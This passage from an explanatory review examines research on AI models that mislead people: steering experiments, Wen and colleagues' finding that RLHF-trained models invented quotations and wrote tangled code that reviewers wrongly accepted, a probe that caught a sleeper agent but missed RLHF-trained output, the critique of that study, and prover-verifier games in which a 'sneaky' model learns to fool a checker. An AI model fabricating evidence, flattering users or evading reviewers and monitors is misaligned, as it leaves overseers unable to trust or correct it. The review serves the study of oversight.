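A good debriefing undoes the influence that the researchers have just measured. To find out whether participants still preferred the wrong product a month later, the researchers would have to leave them misled until then. This might be acceptable for an imaginary fitness tracker but would be hard to justify for a real medicine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how long the changes lasted.

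To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. This was sensible because their assistants might encourage self-blame. But people in distress may be among those most likely to ask a chatbot about a personal problem, and the results can't show how easily it would steer them.

Low stakes probably make steering look easier. Sabour and colleagues' participants had nothing to lose, because the products they chose didn't exist. Akbulut and colleagues gave people a small bonus that they could keep or stake on their chosen investment plan. Compared with the cards, Gemini using manipulative tactics raised the share who changed sides on the funds by 30 percentage points, but raised the share who staked money by only 10 (62% against 52%). The two measures aren't equivalent, because people could stake the bonus on a plan that favoured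 either fund. In the policy experiments, 15% of people with either version of Gemini offered to donate part of their bonus, compared with 12% of those who read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also couldn't check what the assistant told them. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, and stopped people from leaving the browser window so that they wouldn't discover these were fictional. Liu and colleagues banned web searches. Someone choosing a real fitness tracker can read reviews or ask a friend, and might learn that the cheaper model has a sleep sensor the assistant didn't mention.

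On the other hand, each experiment lasted a single session. Over months of use, an assistant could gain a person's trust and adapt to what persuades them. The person would also have more chances to notice the steering, as some of the quiz-takers seem to have done within ten questions.

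## Output that misleads because training rewarded human approval

Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF and then tested whether reviewers had become worse at spotting the models' mistakes. Unlike the researchers in the steering experiments, they did not tell their models which option to push.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" is the main experimental evidence that a model can learn to mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. Other researchers have since found serious problems in how the study's models were trained, so how much it shows about ordinary RLHF is disputed.

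### The hypothesis

Wen and colleagues base their hypothesis on the differences between correctness, human approval and the training reward. Having experts spend enough time to establish correctness is too expensive for training, so RLHF directly increases only the training reward, an inexpensive automatic estimate of human approval.

If the stand-in for human raters gives high scores to arguments with statistics, and inventing a statistic is easier than working out the right answer, the model learns to invent statistics. The training reward goes up but correctness doesn't, a failure AI researchers call reward hacking.

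Reward hacking is often obvious to anyone who sees the result. Wen and colleagues mention a boat in a computer game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because hitting it earned points. They also mention a model that got high marks from an automatic measure of summary quality by writing barely readable summaries.

Misleading people is harder than misleading the stand-in that replaces them during training, because the output has to exploit a weakness that both share. Wen and colleagues expected this to happen because the stand-in learns from people or imitates them. If they were right, human approval would rise more than correctness, and reviewers would accept a larger share of the wrong outputs.

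### The models and the reviewers

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, the collection of long passages from the debate experiments. They first trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, to imitate answers and arguments from the advisers in Michael and colleagues' study. Those advisers had been arguing to win, so the model learned from persuasive examples even before RLHF.

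They then trained two versions, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, taken from Khan and colleagues' study. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on ChatbotArena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and pick the better answer. Developers use such ratings to train and advertise their models, so the general reward model is closer to commercial practice.

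The programming experiment used Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small coding model, and APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model first learned to imitate reference solutions, then trained on 2,165 problems with the two-test substitute for human approval as its reward.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also hired 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering to review programs and kept 10. Dropping the most credulous readers probably lowered the false acceptance rates.

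The reviewers judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions from each dataset. They didn't know which model had written an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. On 200 of the questions, the two models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers reweighted the answers to estimate the overall rates.

### Reviewers accepted more wrong output

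| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Error rate before and after RLHF | False acceptance rate before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two-test reward | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but a developer who judged the models by human approval would have thought they had all got better. Wen and colleagues warn that checking a few examples by hand may not reveal the problem either, because the developer can be misled in the same way as the reviewers.

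The table also shows roughly which outputs received the extra approvals. Approving more wrong outputs raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving more correct ones raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate. If correctness stayed the same, the share of all outputs that were wrong but approved grew by half the sum of the increases in the approval rate and the error rate.

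For programming, that is half the sum of 14.3 and 14.4, or about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, wrong answers accounted for about 8 of the 9.4 extra points of approval. With the task-specific reward, reviewers approved about 11 points more wrong answers and 5 points fewer right ones. By contrast, Palod and colleagues' participants who read the model's reasoning trace became more generous overall, accepting more right and wrong answers.

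Reviewers in the reading task chose between two answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. They did only a little better than that before RLHF, and worse after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. Three minutes with the passage was evidently not enough for most of them to find the answer, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

The exact sizes of the increases are uncertain. If both models got the same half of the 200 matched questions wrong, each false acceptance rate is based on about 100 outputs, and the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 11 to 38 points with the task-specific reward and 5 to 32 points for programming.

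Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily misled reviewers could explain the results. They compared each reviewer's error rate on the two models and found that it rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% (nine of ten) of the programming students. The average increase was statistically significant in all three settings, though barely for programming (p = 0.049).

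Lack of effort doesn't explain the results either. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. The students made more mistakes on programs from the trained model even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

The reviewers also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often marked wrong answers as certainly correct. The students reviewing programs mostly moved to 75% confidence instead, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and didn't want to declare any program free of bugs.

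Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards only for right answers and programs that passed every test, and had people review outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards. Readers often chose "not sure", because this training didn't reward better explanations. This suggests that the choice of reward mattered, and that more training alone doesn't make wrong output so convincing. But the experiment compared a perfect reward with particular flawed ones, and the flaws may not have been typical.

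### What the models learned to do

The reading model often made up evidence before RLHF, and did so more convincingly after. One question was about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals. Both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, the model argued loosely from the general idea that open access cuts publishing costs. Afterwards, it produced what looked like extracts from the article, with named researchers and sums in billions of dollars. A reviewer agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as the reason.

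The trained model also defended the same answer throughout, while the earlier version sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, and reviewers noticed the switch. The trained model's errors of cause and effect were subtler than the earlier version's, which were often obvious. When the trained model quoted real fragments of a passage, it picked ones that seemed to support its wrong answer, so a reader who checked the passage would find them.

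In one programming example, the earlier model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the trained model's passed 26.8%. But the earlier program had a small, clearly named function, and reviewers could see the mistake there. The trained model wrote one long block of tangled loops and conditions, so the reviewers gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed. Across the wrong programs, the trained model wrote more complicated code with fewer separate functions than the earlier model did.

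The reward during training covered only two simple tests per problem, but wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a reviewer wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. Another possible explanation, which is simpler, is that small tests written by different people are much alike, so a program that passes two of them will tend to pass the next few.

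Reviewers also looked for lines that crash in unusual cases, such as code that reads the item before the first one in a list. The trained model wrote fewer of these, which improved the code in that respect. But it also removed the clue that reviewers had used to recognise a bad program, even when the rest of the program had become worse.

### A probe that didn't transfer

If people can't recognise the wrong outputs, a probe might detect them. A probe is a tool that checks a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, for a pattern associated with bad behaviour.

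Wen and colleagues took a probe from earlier work by Anthropic and tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. To build the probe, the earlier researchers gave the model two short exchanges, one in which an AI confirms that it is helpful and one in which it denies this. They subtracted the activations for one exchange from those for the other to get a direction in the model's internal space, then measured how far the activations for a new program lay along that direction. The probe scored 99.3% at picking out the sleeper agent's bad programs, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

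The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues had tried to improve it by training a small neural network on the activations and choosing the best result from many settings.

One plausible reason is that a sleeper agent has two distinct modes and a trigger that switches between them, while the RLHF model has no trigger. It may write a wrong program because it can't solve the problem, in much the same way as it writes a correct one. In that case there would be no internal sign of deceit for the probe to find.

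The test covered only one type of probe and small models, so other probes, or probes on larger models, might detect misleading output from RLHF. But it does mean that a company shouldn't trust a detector only because it catches models that researchers trained to deceive. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released another such model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal this, and they hope others will use it to test auditing methods. A method that works on this model might still miss a model that learned similar behavior in ordinary training.

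### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they posted in 2025. ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had accepted the original paper, published a version as a blog post in 2026. The three researchers had planned to build on the study by using feedback from AI instead of people.

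When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

A possible reason is that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. GPT-4o's judgments could be wrong, but it chose the right answer over 90% of the time when given the full story, so it could evidently understand the stories.

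A model that answers correctly whenever its shortened story contains the answer, and guesses otherwise, would be right about 56% of the time. Correctness therefore had very little room to improve, so the finding that RLHF didn't make the model more accurate was almost inevitable. However, correctness did go up when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. If they used the same shortened stories there, the model must have picked up partial clues from the text or from the wording of the answers.

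The reward models had even less information, since their input included the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. They couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, or a right answer from an equally convincing wrong one. Training therefore encouraged a model that couldn't find the answer to make up a convincing quotation, because nothing in the training could penalise it for doing so.

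Chandna and colleagues' complaint that the paper doesn't mention any of this is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the inputs to each stage of training, and the story is missing from the reward models' inputs. But few readers would have worked out from the table what the reward models were given, because it also leaves the story out of the main model's inputs, even though that model was given a shortened version.

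### The re-run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with several changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering, whereas Wen and colleagues had asked for the answer first.

Besides changing the order, the new prompts instructed the model to work out which answer was correct and warned it that a fact checker would mark any quotation that didn't match the story. They also instructed the reward model not to trust unmatched quotations. These instructions might reduce fabrication even if the stories were still too short.

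With all of these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Reward and accuracy now rose together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

This run can't show which change made the difference, so Chandna and colleagues did another run, called an ablation. They went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story, but kept the newer model and the new prompts.

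| Training run | Stories | Model and prompts | Accuracy | Reward up while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Shortened, hidden from the reward model | Original | Fell slightly | Yes |
| All changes | Complete | New | Rose from 49% to 72% | No |
| Ablation | Shortened, hidden from the reward model | New | Stayed close to guessing | No |
| Nobody has run this | Complete | Original | Unknown | Unknown |

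The ablation shows that most of the gain in accuracy came from complete stories, and that missing information wasn't enough to cause the reward hacking, because the hacking vanished while the information was still missing. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues' summary, which attributes the hacking "entirely" to the missing information. Perhaps the missing information caused the hacking only in combination with the older model or the older prompts.

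The researchers switched to a newer model and new prompts at the same time, so nobody knows which change made the hacking disappear. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, because the effect may not generalise across models if the newer model was responsible, or survive fairly small steps towards realism if the prompts were. The missing run, Llama-2 with the new prompts, is difficult because Llama-2 can take in only 4,096 tokens and the average story is longer than that.

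Chandna and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only when the reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that people approve more outputs without the model being right more often. In the ablation, accuracy barely moved from chance. If the model's arguments also became more persuasive, it would be the kind of model Wen and colleagues were worried about, but testing whether they did would require human reviewers.

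Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so they don't know how convincing their more accurate model was on the 28% of questions it still got wrong. Training could make a model right more often and also make its remaining mistakes harder to notice. A reviewer would then see fewer wrong answers but accept a larger share of them.

They also re-ran only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. Each run with long stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget was small. They didn't repeat the training with the task-specific reward, although they point out that its reward model was never given the stories either.

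For programming, Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and data but didn't repeat the training. About 30% of the problem descriptions (about 35% in their summary) were too long and had their endings cut off. The model also couldn't write more than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged it to write dense programs and could help explain why the programs became harder to read. However, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect.

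### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the original post, which Chandna and colleagues published alongside their own findings. Wen and colleagues maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, and that they never told a model to deceive anyone, gave it deceptive examples or rewarded it for deceiving people. They say they deliberately made the rewards flawed to imitate the flawed supervision that models get in practice. They argue that using an exploitable reward doesn't make the exploitation intentional, because most rewards in use can be exploited.

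They defend the setup as realistic because popular training software often shortens long inputs. The largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't. They hid the story from the reward model because real people can't check a long article for every answer they rate. They also cite experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, in which the judges couldn't see the story either.

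They finish by calling intention "a spectrum". They accept that people may disagree about where their experiment belongs on it, and they think it is useful to study how details such as shortened inputs affect the deception of reviewers.

Nothing suggests that Wen and colleagues wanted their models to fool anyone, so the reply is convincing about intention. It is less convincing about how realistic the setup was. Shortening inputs may be common, but a developer who found that nearly nine in ten questions had become unanswerable would normally fix the problem before training.

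The comparison with the debate experiments is also weak. Khan and colleagues' judges saw which quotations were genuine, and many of them heard an opposing adviser. The reward models had neither help. They also had less information than the human reviewers they stood in for in Wen and colleagues' study, who could consult the passage for three minutes.

That last difference supports Wen and colleagues in one respect. Their models learned to persuade a reader who didn't have the story, but the same arguments also misled people who could check it. This happened even though the flaw in the reward was cruder than the reviewers' own weaknesses.

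Describing the flaws as part of the design changes what the study claims. The paper said it used a "standard RLHF pipeline" and that misleading output "naturally emerges" from ordinary practice. A reader would take this to mean training that a competent developer might carry out. Training a model under deliberately flawed supervision can show how misleading output might arise, but not that it usually does.

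### Two claims to keep apart

The study makes one claim about people and another about training, and the re-examination affects them very differently.

Wen and colleagues claim that reviewers accepted more wrong output from the models after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute this, and none of their findings changes it, because the reviewers misjudged real outputs, whatever had gone wrong in the training. The claim holds for screened but ordinary reviewers working quickly with small models. Wen and colleagues didn't test more or less capable reviewers, or ask for anything more detailed than a judgement of whether an output was correct.

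The evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this increase is now much weaker. In the setting that Chandna and colleagues re-ran, the warning sign in training disappeared once the set-up became more realistic. The task-specific version has the same gap in its reward model. The programming setting has the fewest known faults, but it least resembles ordinary RLHF because it used a hand-made reward of two easy tests instead of a reward model trained on people's ratings.

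Other researchers still cite the study to support the claim about training. For instance, *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, a 2026 paper on AI models that read images, cites it as demonstrating that RLHF can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate. This wording is defensible because RLHF did have that effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but a reader could easily take "can" to mean "usually does".

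Some separate evidence suggests that training on approval encourages misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, over 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In a test of political neutrality, empty rhetoric rose by about 6% and vague "weasel words" by about 10%. The experiment measured the model's language and the ratings it received, so it doesn't show whether anyone accepted more wrong answers.

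Training on people's preferences can also directly reward a model for agreeing with users, even when they are mistaken. In data that Anthropic had collected for RLHF, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, according to an analysis described in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. A developer asks annotators to judge quality and can train or replace the careless ones, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up may only have found the answer pleasant to read. Training on users' clicks could therefore produce misleading output even if training on careful annotators' ratings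 didn't.

The most useful next experiment would be to have people review outputs from a model trained with complete stories, before and after RLHF, and compare how many wrong outputs they accept. If the false acceptance rate still rose by about 20 points, the claim about training would be much stronger than it was in 2024. If it didn't, the original increase probably came from the missing stories, the old model or the old prompts.

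### Where unintended misleading begins

Wen and colleagues call misleading output unintended if nobody steered the model towards it through prompts, training examples or rewards. They count the sleeper agent's output as intended because researchers trained it to write bad code. They also count as intended the output of a model trained on rewards that other researchers had built to be exploited. The game-playing boat's behaviour is unintended but not misleading. The output of their own models is supposed to be both unintended and misleading.

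This distinction is hard to apply to the programming reward. Wen and colleagues knew that a program could pass two easy tests and still be wrong, and they chose the reward partly because human reviewers had the same weakness. In their reply, they refer to rewards with "synthetic" flaws. Unlike researchers who build a reward to be exploited, they were imitating human reviewers and didn't have a particular misbehaviour in mind. That difference is real, but it depends on the researchers' intentions, which can't be determined from the training code.

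It is even harder to judge whether misleading output is deliberate when a developer learns from experience. Suppose a company accidentally shortens the documents it uses in training, and the resulting model invents quotations. This is clearly unintended. Then an engineer finds the cause, but the managers decide that longer inputs cost too much, and the company trains its next model the same way. The company still doesn't want invented quotations, but it now expects them. That is different from intending them, though customers would be right to blame the company more for the second model than for the first.

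OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, it had become too flattering to be reliable. OpenAI presumably did not intend the flattery. Whether it was misleading depends on the question. If the model agreed with a false medical claim and the user believed it, the user accepted a wrong output, but if it praised a mediocre poem, there is no ground truth to compare the praise with, so a false acceptance rate can't be calculated.

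Intention makes no difference to someone reviewing the output, because an invented quotation is equally hard to recognise whether it came from an accident, a cost-saving decision or a deliberate experiment. It matters more to someone choosing a detector, as the failed probe suggests. To judge what ordinary RLHF does, we mainly need to know whether developers commonly train models this way, whatever they intend.

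"Unintended" also describes only the developers' aims and doesn't specify what the model is doing. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about theoretical work on RLHF when people see only part of a situation, gives an example. A user asks a question, and the model gives the answer the user wants, then changes a file out of the user's sight so that the answer appears to be true. The user approves, and training makes the behaviour more likely. No developer intended this, so it fits Wen and colleagues' definition. But the model's success depends on the user not seeing the change, and a model that learned to take this into account when choosing its actions would already be a strategic system.

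## Wrong solutions trained to pass a checker

Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead reviewers although nobody asked them to. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, deliberately trained a model to mislead. They rewarded it when a much smaller model accepted its wrong solutions to school maths problems as right. They wanted the small model to get better at catching errors, and the large one to write solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility.

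### How the game works

The large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier. Both belong to the GPT-4 family, and according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a post about the study, training the prover had taken about a thousand times as much computing power. The problems are short word problems with known answers. Each round of training goes like this:

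1. The researchers collect solutions to each problem, half of them right and half wrong, and train the verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover on a separate set of problems, telling it each time to play one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.
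3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover could easily fool the first verifier. Its successful tricks became training examples for the next verifier, so it had to find new ones, which took more training in later rounds.

The sneaky prover is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and is told it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. It was also trained with feedback on which of its wrong solutions passed the checker, whereas GPT-4 had only its instructions when it lied to judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies.

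A solution gets a reward of −1 if its score is no higher than the average for other solutions to the same problem. If its score is higher, the reward is the difference when the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and minus the difference when it doesn't. In this invented example, the verifier gives four solutions an average score of 3.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
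|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Right and convincing | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Right but unconvincing | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky prover is rewarded for a wrong solution only if the verifier accepts it, and the helpful prover must likewise write correct solutions that the verifier can follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put being right or wrong ahead of being convincing, but it worked less well. The two roles soon developed distinct writing styles, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise these instead of checking the maths.

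### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues borrow two standards from the mathematical theory of proofs. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Suppose the verifier is an accountant checking tax calculations done by an AI. Completeness fails if the AI gets a calculation wrong, or if she rejects a correct one. Soundness fails if the AI could produce even one wrong calculation that she would accept. She could ensure soundness by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting correct calculations by accepting everything, but either way she would be ignoring the other standard.

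The false acceptance rates in human experiments are weaker evidence of soundness than they seem. They are averages over the wrong outputs the experimenter chose to show, while soundness depends on the worst outputs the AI could produce. For example, if an accountant accepts only 5% of wrong calculations, an AI that learned which ones she accepts could write only those.

Kirchner and colleagues don't expect perfect soundness from people or from models. They tested their verifiers by training new sneaky provers to attack them. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack for the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power still lost to some attacks until the fourth round. The researchers acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against all possible provers. Training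 provers to attack a person would take far more of her judgements than anyone could collect.

The researchers also prove that, if the prover can write any possible solution, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both standards hold. The proof assumes that the verifier commits to a way of checking first and that the prover then responds as well as it can. The order matters because the game has dysfunctional solutions when the prover moves first, as Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved when they introduced prover-verifier games. A company following the verifier-first rule would choose a review procedure that works even if the AI knows what it is.

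### What the sneaky solutions looked like

OpenAI published two of its sneaky prover's wrong answers to a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that five times nine is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications in the later answer are correct, so a reader has to compare it with the question to find the mistake.

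Another solution from the third round concerns the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calculated the cost of four gallons instead of three. The other steps are correct.

Kirchner and colleagues checked whether this was a general trend by having GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions from each round. In later rounds, the worst portion of a solution still got a very low score, but the average score rose, which suggests that each solution had fewer flaws and more sound reasoning around them.

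But some of the later solutions had errors that most adults would notice. In another third-round example, the prover writes that November has 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67. The verifier gave this solution a high score too.

### Two tests with people

According to the paper's abstract, people became more accurate at judging helpful solutions as training went on, and less accurate at judging sneaky ones. These results come from separate tests, and the test with sneaky solutions is much weaker.

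| | Main test | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75 | 10 |
| Time limit per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Source of the solutions | Helpful prover, starting model, and a model trained only for right answers | Sneaky prover, and provers from two variants of the training |
| Order | Random | Earlier rounds first, over a month |
| Accuracy over the rounds | Rose for the helpful prover | Fell for the sneaky prover |

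In the main test, contractors judged whether each solution was correct, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. They received no feedback and worked for at most four hours each, to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and needed less time to reach a correct verdict. By the end, they were about as accurate on these solutions as on the starting model's, although the helpful prover was much better at maths. The paper charts human accuracy but doesn't give the percentages.

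The prover's role was to be helpful, but some of its solutions were wrong. These were unintended errors, like those in ordinary AI output. Kirchner and colleagues showed contractors roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They report overall accuracy, so the false acceptance rate could have improved more or less than the false alarm rate.

In the pilot, the contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions started comparatively high and fell over the rounds. The researchers call this test "potentially flawed" because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue or boredom could have lowered their accuracy even if the later solutions were no harder, while practice could have hidden part of a real increase in difficulty. The main test used a random order, which separates these effects from the effect of training.

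Another result from the pilot is weak evidence against fatigue. The same test included solutions from a variant in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. Contractors' accuracy on these solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds, although fatigue should have lowered it too. But the effect of fatigue could have been hidden if these solutions had become easier to judge.

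The main test didn't include any sneaky solutions, so the evidence that they became harder for people to judge comes from a test with ten contractors and a questionable design. The examples and GPT-4's ratings make the result plausible but don't show how large the effect was.

### Right answers that people couldn't follow

The main test also showed that a model's solutions can become harder to review even when the model isn't rewarded for misleading anyone. Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only to get right answers, using an automatic check of the final number and no verifier. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

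Contractors took longer to judge these solutions than the starting model's, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reviewer is most needed.

This prover was rewarded only for getting the right final number, so its training did not encourage it to keep the earlier steps readable. Wen and colleagues proposed a different cause for their approval-trained models, which can gain approval by hiding mistakes. The extra errors may also include many false alarms, since a contractor who can't follow a correct solution may well reject it.

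Developers now train many reasoning models for right answers, so it matters whether these models show the same effect. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models, including ten reasoning models, and used an AI model to grade their text. Four of the reasoning models sometimes wrote near-gibberish before giving a readable answer, while the other six, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, did not. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist re-ran the test of DeepSeek R1 through a different hosting company. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the gibberish disappeared. R1 also answered more questions correctly, which suggests that the first company ran a damaged version. Jose replied that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, though he still found some of its other results interesting.

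People find R1's reasoning hard to read even when it isn't gibberish. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated four kinds of reasoning, with 25 people per kind. R1's was the hardest to follow and the most mentally demanding. But when the researchers trained smaller models on each kind, R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four.

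The participants rated the text but didn't look for errors in it. A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that people would reject a wrong answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the reasoning trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to produce work that people can check. Their helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the helpful prover at about 60% and that of the other at about 80%.

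At those rates, the legible model gets 40 problems in 100 wrong and the other model 20. Reviewers would therefore accept fewer wrong solutions from the legible model only if they accepted each one less than half as often. OpenAI reported "nearly twice as many errors" with the other model, so legibility seems to have roughly halved the contractors' error rate. If their false acceptance rate fell by the same proportion, they would accept about the same number of wrong solutions from either model. Legibility would still help if someone could send the rejected solutions back for another attempt.

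The legibility tax may be higher than necessary because the helpful prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to make the result readable.

Kim and Lee built a similar system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote each of the solver's solutions for a small verifier and was rewarded for keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator tried to get wrong solutions past the verifier, and was given the true answer so that it could avoid it.

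| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But Kim and Lee acknowledge that no people took part. They observed that the translated solutions generally became shorter and better structured, which is promising, but nobody has measured whether reviewers can find mistakes in them.

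The comparison with the original game also probably makes the new one look better than it is. Kim and Lee used much older and weaker models than today's, and their version of the original game lost far more accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues' did. Kim and Lee suggest that the loss may also be due to the lack of any reasoning before the written proof.

A faithful translator also poses a problem for reviewers, because it has to present the solver's answers clearly even when they are wrong, as 43% were on the test problems. Kim and Lee note in their proof that in such cases the faithful translator is also trying to trick the verifier. In practice, they changed the reward so that it falls as a wrong solution becomes more convincing than average. Only a test with people could show whether this keeps a tidy wrong answer from being more persuasive than a messy one.

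The tax seems to vary between models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the beginnings of correct reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weak models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi K2 was third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The readers were models, so the ranking might be different for people.

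Even a perfectly legible solution may not reveal how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can check the solution, whatever reasoning produced it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step affected the model's answer, and found that when the answer was correct, the text was a poor guide to which steps mattered. This matters less to someone checking a sum than to someone who wants to know why an assistant recommended one product over another.

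### From a small model to a person

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model seemed to carry over to people. If it does, a developer could improve legibility without paying people to judge thousands of solutions, but someone trying to mislead reviewers could also practise on a cheap model. OpenAI's contractors did something similar by hand when they tested their planted bugs on an AI critic. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to produce flawed examples for training such critics.

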